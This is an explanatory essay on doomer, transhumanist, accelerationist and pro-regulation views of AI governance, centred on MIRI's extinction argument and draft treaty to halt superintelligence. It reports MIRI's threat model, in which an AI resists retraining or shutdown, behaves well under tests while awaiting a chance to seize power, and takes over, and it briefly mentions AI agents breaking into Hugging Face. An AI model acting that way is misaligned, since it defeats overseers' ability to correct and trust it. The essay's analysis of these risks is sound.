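# Doomers, transhumanists, accelerationists and advocates of regulation: four views on how AI should be governed

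## The four positions and the question of trust in AI companies

People who expect artificial intelligence to change the world disagree about how fast companies should build it, who should set that pace, and whether the companies deserve trust. Most of their proposals come from one of four positions. Doomers think advanced AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity, and want development to stop. Transhumanists want AI to help people overcome aging, disease and death. Accelerationists want markets to set the pace, with little or no law specific to AI. Advocates of regulation want development to continue under binding legal duties, especially for the largest developers.

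Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual task. People who expect it soon usually think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. AI systems already do some of this work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in its filing for a stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The four positions differ over how far writing code under human direction is from designing a successor alone.

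An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed millions but let civilisation recover would fall outside the definition. Leaders of AI companies have also expressed this worry. Kaste recalls in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a 2023 statement that acknowledged a "risk of extinction from AI".

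Alignment means making an AI system, including one smarter than people, pursue the aims its designers or users intend. An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly may still serve nobody else. A reader who replied to *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on the web forum LessWrong, pointed out that research on controllable AI also gives a tool to whoever already holds power.

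A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models. Lawmakers usually define the category by revenue and by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The 2023 US executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) object in *The Stories We Govern By* that such a threshold equates size with danger and misses what happens after a model is released.

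### What each position wants, and whom it trusts

"Doomer" is often a term of abuse; the neutral term is "existential-risk pessimist". The best-known proponent of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. As Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise it, MIRI argues that companies are deliberately training systems to pursue goals, and that a superintelligence whose goals differed from ours would gather resources and control. Humanity would die, either because it was in the way or as a side effect. MIRI wants governments to decide together, with an international "off switch" that could halt development everywhere. Its distrust extends even to honest, well-meaning companies, because they too would fail if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and competition leaves them little time to learn.

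Transhumanists are most concerned with the illness and death that people already suffer and that better technology might prevent. People who would never call themselves transhumanists share this concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lost his father in 2006 to a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later, raising the recovery rate from 50 to 95 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* describes an interview in which he calls this a driving force behind his work. Transhumanism is a view about what AI is for, and it leaves more open than the other three positions about who should decide. A transhumanist who thinks alignment is nearly solved has reason to back the fastest builder, while one who doubts it has reason to wait, because human extinction would rule out any cures. Transhumanists' trust in AI companies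 likewise depends on results. Amodei conceded in August 2026 that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026).

Accelerationists fear stagnation more than accidents. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is the usual statement of the view, calls markets "a discovery machine" and believes that more technology can solve any material problem. Accelerationists therefore want entrepreneurs and their customers to decide the pace of development. In their view, nobody has to trust a particular company, because competition is supposed to discipline all of them. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who once carried the movement's tag in his online profile, applies the same reasoning to AI systems. In a November 2026 debate with the AI-risk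 campaigner Liron Shapira, reported in Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he argued that no single AI can take control of the future in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre.

Among AI companies, accelerationists distrust those that ask for rules. They suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates, for instance by shutting out their smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the attack and judged, from long experience of corporate spin, that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The suspicion has some basis, though. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions,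 and They All Crave Power* (2023) makes the same complaint from the opposite political direction, arguing that the rules OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were then seeking would be expensive to obey and would probably protect the leaders from start-ups. The risk of capture is a good reason to read a proposed rule closely, but it is little help in judging whether the danger exists, because a company can profit from a true warning.

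Advocates of regulation consider voluntary commitments weak because no law obliges a company to keep these public promises. They want legislatures and regulators to set the rules, and they would trust a company roughly as far as someone can inspect and penalise it. They disagree about what the rules are for. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that talk of superintelligence undermines effective governance. Other supporters want regulation because they fear catastrophe. Amodei, answering the charge of regulatory capture, said that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as something that "constrains corporate power and benefits ordinary people".

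One objection to this position comes from inside the industry. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026, saying the companies were not "nearly careful enough". He also argued that specific rules or new laws would not be enough and that the companies' culture has to change. thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that people determined to game a rule will find a way. A law can require a safety report much more easily than it can make the people writing the report care whether it is right.

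### Where the labels came from

The idea of runaway machine intelligence is older than any of the four camps. I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1966, and Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005 popularised it as the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* says the people who now argue about it first met on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist and strongly optimistic online group of the mid-1990s. (Justen discloses that a large funder of AI-safety work pays for the journalism centre that employs him.) The list's members included Yudkowsky, then a teenager; Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*; and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky, now the most famous doomer, began as a transhumanist and, on the question of speed, an accelerationist. In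 1998 he declared "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" to be "the Interim Meaning of Life". He changed his mind when he tried to work out how to design a benevolent AI, in a technical agenda of 2001, and never found an answer that satisfied him.

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic came out of the same small circle, and the last two were founded partly out of distrust. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks. Google later bought DeepMind. OpenAI's backers, including Elon Musk, founded it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with AI. In 2021 Amodei and six other senior staff left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Amodei told an interviewer that he left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders.

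Meanwhile, people worried about AI gained institutions and money. Yudkowsky's readers gathered at LessWrong. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reason, shifted some of its attention from global poverty to the survival of future generations. Its largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, was sceptical at first but made AI risk an official focus in 2016. It has since spent more than $530 million on AI risk, by Justen's count. This money is much of what accelerationists are referring to when they complain of a well-financed doomsday "cult".

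The split became public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Musk signed it, but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that week. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that a pause was too little. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased facial recognition, objected that speculation was crowding out attention to present harms. A Twitter movement calling itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, dismissed the predicted catastrophe as fantasy.

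Roger Zelazny used the word "accelerationist" for the revolutionaries in his 1967 novel *Lord of Light*, and the critic Benjamin Noys revived it in 2010 for a strand of French philosophy, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia*. The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed. It once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared it to "election integrity", which everyone supports but people define differently.

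### How others have drawn the map

The 2023 forum post on the "public debate" sorts people into doomers, "boosters" and "realists", who worry most about what powerful people will do with AI. It points out that any two of these groups can side against the third. Doomers and realists both think AI is dangerous, realists and boosters both see extinction as a distraction, and doomers and boosters both think human-level AI may be close, which realists doubt. Alliances between these groups may therefore be principled even when they look opportunistic.

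Oldenburg and Papyshev made the most systematic comparison. They took one text from each of three groups (existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars): MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an organisation that puts marginalised communities first. They compared the texts on four dimensions: the future each envisions, the social order it favours, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much room it leaves for human choice. On social order and human choice, the texts disagree about who should hold power. MIRI favours central, global coordination, Andreessen favours entrepreneurs, and DAIR favours the communities that a technology affects, which it believes should be free to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts treat the future as fixed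 unless the reader adopts the proposed remedy, and that this narrows what governments consider. They recommend a pragmatic approach of monitoring actual effects and revising rules accordingly.

Three documents are limited evidence, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their work a snapshot and leave a full taxonomy to others. They also chose manifesto-style texts. Writers are most likely to claim that everything depends on one decision when they write a manifesto, so the shared fatalism may come from the genre more than from the camps. "Disaster follows unless we act" is also a conditional warning, which is weaker than determinism. The doomers' argument is the hardest case for the paper's pragmatism. Nuclear regulators learned from accidents, but if the first AI catastrophe is final, nobody will be able to learn from it. Oldenburg and Papyshev raise this objection themselves and leave it unresolved.

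Other classifications reflect current politics. Hausenloy (2025), writing about the Trump administration, found accelerationists, national-security hawks and a populist right. In September 2026, the month in which Amodei called for a slower pace, three news organisations published guides for general readers. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), written for NPR, sorts people by community and belief. It separates "safetyists", who do research and campaign, from effective altruists, who mostly provide funding, and includes people who regard AI as a normal technology. An AFP article published in The Standard of Hong Kong distinguishes doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle of large companies. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorts executives by the speed they want and politicians by whether they would regulate.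 Nearly every classification puts Amodei in a different group.

| Map | Groups | Amodei's place |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy, April 2025 | Accelerationists, national-security hawks, populist right | Ally of the hawks |
| McQue, for NPR, September 2026 | Among others: effective accelerationists and the tech right, populist right, safetyists, effective altruists, AI ethics | Aligned with the effective altruists |
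| The Standard, from AFP, September 2026 | Doomers, accelerationists, cautious middle | Doomer |
| The New York Times, September 2026 | Executives: slow down, shifted, in the middle, speed up. Politicians: regulate, don't regulate | Slow down |

Neither AFP nor the New York Times has a separate category for transhumanists, probably because people in nearly every camp now hope AI will help cure disease. The New York Times also sorts politicians only roughly. It lists John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, under "regulate", although he told a reporter he favoured a "light touch".

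### Why the labels fit people badly

Amodei gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer, and has dismissed the doomers' arguments as "gobbledegook". He runs a frontier AI developer, asks for regulation and hopes AI will lead to cures, which puts him in at least two of the four positions. By November 2026 his critics had begun accusing him of wanting to hand human control over to AI. He called this "absurd", though The Straits Times notes that in a February interview he had spoken of wanting to hand over to AI the cases where lives or safety are at stake.

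That same month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a "MisAnthropic" statement on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that at least 80 people had signed, including Tegmark. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) also names Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of accelerationism, as a signatory. It cautions that the letter is an accusation about conduct, not a technical test of the company's models. Still, people who want opposite things from AI had agreed not to trust Anthropic. *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, from the hostile newsletter The Dossier, called both Anthropic and the campaigners behind the statement doomers, a use so broad that the word means little beyond disapproval.

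Altman has changed his position more than once. He signed the extinction statement and told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulation for powerful models. By mid-2025 he described progress as gradual and manageable, but in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, he agreed that development should slow. Musk has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 percent, yet he founded an AI company, xAI, and spent heavily to elect Donald Trump, who rejects a slowdown. Musk later endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

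It is better to treat the four views as positions that a person can adopt, combine or drop than as groups that people belong to. Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year and gives a 5% chance that every human body will have been replaced by a silicon one by 2050, yet puts the probability of doom at "literally zero". Robinson distrusts OpenAI but is not very worried about extinction. One commenter on the 2023 forum post described himself as a little bit doomer and a little bit accelerationist, because he feared AI but also feared that humans could not stop climate change on their own.

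A draft treaty, a statute or a company's promise is easier to judge than a label, and three questions help. Who decides the pace: governments acting together, one legislature, the companies, or their customers? What makes a company keep its word once doing so becomes expensive? And what evidence would count against the position? Advocates answer the last question least often. Narayanan told Shapira that he expects events "way, way crazier" than the Hugging Face attack, and that he still rules out the death of all humans. Doomers have the opposite problem, because nobody would survive the event that would prove them right. They therefore need to name something earlier and smaller that would show them to be wrong.

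## The proposal to halt superintelligence by treaty

MIRI has made the fullest case for stopping AI development. It argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and it has drafted a treaty to keep anyone from building it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They write, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In *The Problem*, MIRI's shorter version of the argument, its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

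### Why MIRI expects extinction

The argument starts from how companies make AI systems. Engineers write a learning algorithm, which adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Training rewards behaviour, and many different inner goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People came to crave sweet and fatty food because such cravings once led to good nutrition, and then they invented junk food. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* says an AI system might likewise end up with an aim as different from human flourishing "as sucralose is from sugar".

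Researchers divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that a very capable system could safely pursue, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt any chosen goal at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because a badly specified goal can cause harm only once developers are able to give a system the goal they specify.

MIRI expects AI systems to pursue even strange goals persistently, rather than half-heartedly enough to be harmless. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, and long projects require working around obstacles. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. If a system like that acted in the world, people trying to retrain it or switch it off would be obstacles too, because it is more likely to achieve almost any goal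 if it keeps running and keeps that goal. It would have reason to resist them even if it didn't fear death or hate people.

MIRI then argues that people would lose the resulting conflict. It expects a superintelligence to be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do, completing about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI grants that thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster, but expects such a system to find ways to need fewer of them. It also rejects the hope, drawn from the economics of trade, that a superior being would still gain by trading with us, arguing that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

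The last premise is that humanity gets no second attempt. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and repairing what broke. But a test in which an AI system has no real chance to seize power cannot show what it would do if it had one, because a friendly system would behave the same way as a hostile one waiting for an opportunity. The first informative test would therefore be one in which the system could seize power, and people might not survive it.

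Some of these premises have better support than others. Few researchers dispute that developers lack precise control over what a model learns, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had no solution for steering a superintelligence. The claim that whatever goals emerge will be lethal goes further and relies heavily on the evolutionary analogy, although MIRI concedes that deep learning is "much less random than natural selection". The premise about a single attempt depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter estimated that a three-year period of work on nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. During those years, developers could study systems that were almost able to seize power.

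### Why a sincere company would not be enough

MIRI doubts the companies' sincerity. It calls their work on aligning superintelligence minimal and often "a fig leaf to ward off regulation", and points out that OpenAI disbanded its superintelligence alignment team ten months after announcing it. But its argument about trust would also apply to a sincere company, which would know no more about how to align a superintelligence. If such a company recognised this and stopped, its less careful rivals would carry on.

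The second half of that argument explains how people can build something they fear. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would go on without him. Each may be right that stopping alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Accelerationists give the same reason for not pausing.

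MIRI also distrusts governments to build superintelligence themselves. Even a well-funded public crash programme to solve alignment would probably fail, it argues, because officials could not tell the few people with sound ideas from the many with strong incentives to oversell bad ones. Most advocates of regulation rely on inspection, but MIRI thinks no inspector yet knows what a safe superintelligence would look like. The draft treaty instead relies on counting chips and arithmetic operations, which inspectors can do.

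### What the draft agreement would stop

Members of Congress had asked Yudkowsky and Soares for concrete proposals. The two write in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they "are not policy experts", and they left the drafting to MIRI's technical governance team. The full version appeared in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses its fifteen articles. The United States and China would sign first and form an Executive Council, and other countries would join later. A technical agency under the Council would keep the registers, send inspectors and propose changes to the limits.

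The draft limits the number of operations used in training and the amount of computing hardware. It measures hardware in units of the H100, a standard Nvidia chip for training AI.

| Limit | Rule | Effect today |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | Developers report the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | Stops nothing outright; covers anything beyond roughly a week's work for 16 H100s |
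| 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Ban | Stops major upgrades to existing models, including those that anyone can download |
| 10^24 operations | Ban | Stops new models the size of DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24), and everything larger |
| Computing power of more than 16 H100s, about $500,000 of chips in 2025 | Owners register the chips and keep them in monitored facilities | Ends private, unmonitored use of clusters bigger than a well-funded university laboratory's |

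The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which the 2023 US executive order began to apply. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10^25, so no company could legally train a successor to any of today's leading models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, and the technical agency could authorise larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

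The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so cheating with a legal, unmonitored cluster would be slow. Countries would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster, and would update the register every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and could destroy them only under supervision. MIRI thinks this is feasible because the supply chain depends on so few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC's machines come from one Dutch firm, ASML.

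The most contentious provision is a ban on some research. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the treaty would then permit models as capable as those it was written to prevent. A single discovery can bring more than a year's progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The draft would therefore prohibit or control research on more efficient general-purpose training, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues believe these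 controls are manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

The verification scheme has gaps. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100s. But 10,000 H100s at full speed reach 10^24 operations in little more than a day, and 10^26 in about four months. To find smaller data centres, the treaty depends on sales records, police work and informants. The procedure for surprise inspections is also weak, because each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so China and the United States would each have to consent to inspections on their own soil. The drafters took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect each power to rely on its own spies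 as well, and the draft forbids interference with satellites and other remote monitoring.

The draft is also weaker now than when it was written. It lets people run existing models because it assumes those models are safe to run. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues warned that once a model can substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control its use as well, by more invasive means. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing over 90% of the contributions to the company's code. Writing code under direction is only part of AI research, but a treaty drafted today could not simply assume that existing models are safe to run.

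### What would happen to states that refuse

Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, or sooner in an emergency, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not annex territory. Abecassis, one of the drafters, suggests thinking of the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a common threat.

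*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues hopefully that no state that understood the danger would want to race to build superintelligence, just as North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea did build them, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions failed to stop it. Most of their precedents for using force involve Iran, including the Stuxnet computer attack on its uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025.

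The draft also defines any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. If a country outside the treaty trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download today, members would have a legal ground for using force, provided they judged force necessary and proportionate. The drafters reason that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They are probably right, but under this rule members could go to war over a system that turned out to be harmless.

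Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They suggest that before lifting it, governments might want to see alignment researchers solve problems over several years, and a consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion of the draft, *New report*, a commenter answered the complaint that the proposal lacks an exit plan by pointing out that it creates a body able to change the rules. It is harder to say what evidence that body could accept. If tests on weaker systems reveal little about a superintelligence, as *The Problem* argues, then years of success on those systems should not reassure anyone either. MIRI's argument seems to require a theory that predicts how a system's behaviour changes once it could take power, a much more demanding condition than a good record.

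### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The public demands have become stronger since 2023, and they are now addressed to different parties. In its pause letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no leading laboratory paused.

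Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The heads of the leading laboratories could also sign, because the statement did not require them to do anything. The signatures were useful evidence that the worry was respectable, but the statement was of little use as a policy. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) argued that many people favoured international control but few had written down what it would involve. Its draft treaty borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, as MIRI's would two years later.

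The Future of Life Institute released its next major statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The second condition was new, and it meant that even a superintelligence that scientists considered safe would need the public's consent. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the number above 50,000.

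*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio among the first signatories, but also Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They did not all understand the demand in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Signing the statement is therefore weak evidence of support for MIRI's treaty, which would stop far more than superintelligence.

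In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow from the 5% figure, since a person may want some regulation and still want superintelligence soon. The 64% figure is better evidence, although the institute was campaigning on the question.

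Campaigners have since called for a treaty. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply in the same magazine, Persuasion, objected that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." States have come close to doing so with the international protocol against lasers designed to blind soldiers, which Scher and colleagues cite. They admit, however, that the protocol forbids using and transferring such weapons but not testing them. MIRI's treaty would have to go further and prevent anyone from building a first prototype.

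### Does the case need near-certainty?

Many people who take the danger seriously do not accept that extinction is nearly certain. Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *More Was Possible*, finds it full of "premises that aren't fully explained". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, treat the book as the nearest thing to a standard case for doom and complain that it provides little evidence for the claim in its title. Their business gives them an interest in the answer, but their complaint is partly fair, because analogies with evolution and chess can show how a catastrophe might happen but not that it has a 90% chance of happening.

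MIRI argues for the high number by comparing the problem to a lottery. In its view, someone who says good and bad outcomes are equally likely because we do not know what a superintelligence would do is like someone who expects even odds in a lottery because they will either win or lose. MIRI argues that most goals a system might have would leave no room for people, just as most lottery tickets lose. The comparison holds if training picks goals more or less at random from all possible ones, but it is much weaker if training on human writing and human approval makes goals that people could live with more likely. How much more likely remains the central disagreement.

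The treaty's drafters' second reply is that their case does not depend on the high estimate of the risk. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk at around 10%, and that no government would license a nuclear plant with anything like that chance of killing everyone. Their evidence is somewhat weaker than "many" suggests. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so most gave less. Still, the reply shows that a person can reject the claim in the book's title and want drastic action.

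Arguing from a 10% chance of extinction does not show that this treaty is the right action, because the treaty carries risks of its own. In an invented example, it might halve the chance of extinction but carry a 5% chance of a comparable disaster, such as a permanent world dictatorship. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90%, the treaty would remove 45 percentage points of risk and add five. If the starting figure is 10%, it would remove five points and add five, even before counting the harm to people now alive who might have had better medicine without decades of delay. In that case, a shorter pause or strict licensing might be the better choice. MIRI's confidence that extinction is likely therefore matters to its case for the treaty, even though the drafters would prefer to argue from 10%.

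The disagreement also affects how campaigners talk. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a split between incrementalists, who think cautious language keeps them welcome in government and industry, and MIRI, which thinks the public is tired of it. Each side believes what it says and also thinks saying it is good tactics. Claiming in a title that everyone will die may attract people who would be unmoved by a 10% estimate, but it may also make the 10% case look like a retreat.

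### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject more of MIRI's view. (This Narayanan is a different person from the accelerationist Prakash Narayanan.) *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it calls "normal" even though they changed the world. After a method is invented, companies have to build products from it, and people and organisations have to rearrange their work around those products, which has usually taken decades. Adoption is even slower in risky fields such as medicine, because users demand proof that a system works.

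They also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI system can affect the world only through the access people give it, and people can limit that access with permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic shut-offs, as they do with other machines they do not fully trust. A business that hands important decisions to a system before it has proved reliable on smaller ones will usually regret it. On this view, people can stay in control without solving alignment perfectly.

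Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents from any source. If criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails, for example, better email filters help whichever model they use. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such controls get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that they leave society dependent on a few suppliers whose failure would affect everyone.

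Scher and colleagues respond to the general idea of defending and adapting, but not to these two authors. They argue that some technologies favour the attacker, and that biological weapons may be one. Even where defenders would eventually win, as perhaps in computer security, AI may for a time be able to break into systems that nobody has yet secured. They consider it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against, and give examples but no estimate. Their argument about the transition period is strong, but the rest is more speculative.

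The two sides differ most over whether AI can become powerful only as fast as people adopt it. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories is good protection against a system that gains influence only when customers grant it, but poor protection against one that improves inside the company that built it, and AI companies have been among the quickest to adopt their own products. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that a system that writes most of a company's code still works with the permissions its employees grant. An AI system that gained lasting power nobody had given it would count against their view, while a long period in which systems far more capable than today's stayed under ordinary controls would count against MIRI's. The second test would take much longer, and MIRI would object that a system might pass it by waiting to seek power.

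### Would the treaty itself concentrate power?

A government that can inspect every large computer and question researchers about their ideas has powers that a worse government could abuse. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". They reply that the United States already restricts nuclear research, inspects nuclear plants and controls exports, and that private owners would keep their chips. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, also on the book's website, adds that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and that banning one more technology would not either.

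The comparison with nuclear treaties holds only while dangerous AI needs rare equipment, since ordinary people own computers but not centrifuges. Scher and colleagues warn that if forbidden research continued in secret and training kept needing less computing power, consumer machines would eventually become dangerous. They agree that monitoring those machines would be wrong. The treaty's technical agency could meanwhile lower the 16-chip limit. A regime that began by monitoring data centres would then have to become more intrusive or fail.

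MIRI's main defence of the treaty, despite its authoritarian risk, is that the alternative is worse. Whoever builds an aligned superintelligence first could gain unrivalled power, and that might be between one and ten people at a private company. This is a serious argument for a halt if alignment has a fair chance of success. But MIRI forecasts that developers will almost certainly fail to align a superintelligence. In that case there is little chance of anyone using one to become a dictator, and extinction is almost the only danger left to justify the treaty's authoritarian risk. MIRI may think that is enough, but it cannot use the fears of extinction and of an AI-powered tyrant at full strength together, because the more likely one is, the less likely the other becomes.

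The draft deals less well with power between countries than with power within them. The United States and China, the two members of the initial Council, could amend the treaty between themselves, while other countries in the treaty could only submit recommendations. A country that left would have a year to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Members could attack states suspected of breaking the limits, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. Because the Council acts by consensus, it apparently could not condemn an American or Chinese strike without the attacker's agreement.

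Different drafting could correct some of this. A wider membership could vote on amendments, and a Council member could lose its veto over inspections and reviews that concern itself. Neither change would loosen the limits on training. But Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that the rules could change quickly, and gave the United States and China their place because no agreement would work without both. Each protection for other countries would reduce the power of those two.

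## The transhumanist argument about when to build superintelligence

MIRI's treaty would halt development for decades if necessary. About 170,000 people die every day, and transhumanists hope that superintelligence could end aging and cure the diseases that cause most of those deaths. If they are right, people would die during a long halt who could have been saved, but a launch that goes wrong would also kill people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to work out which loss would be greater. He reached nearly opposite answers in two papers written 23 years apart, because he counted different people in each.

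### Counting everyone who could ever live

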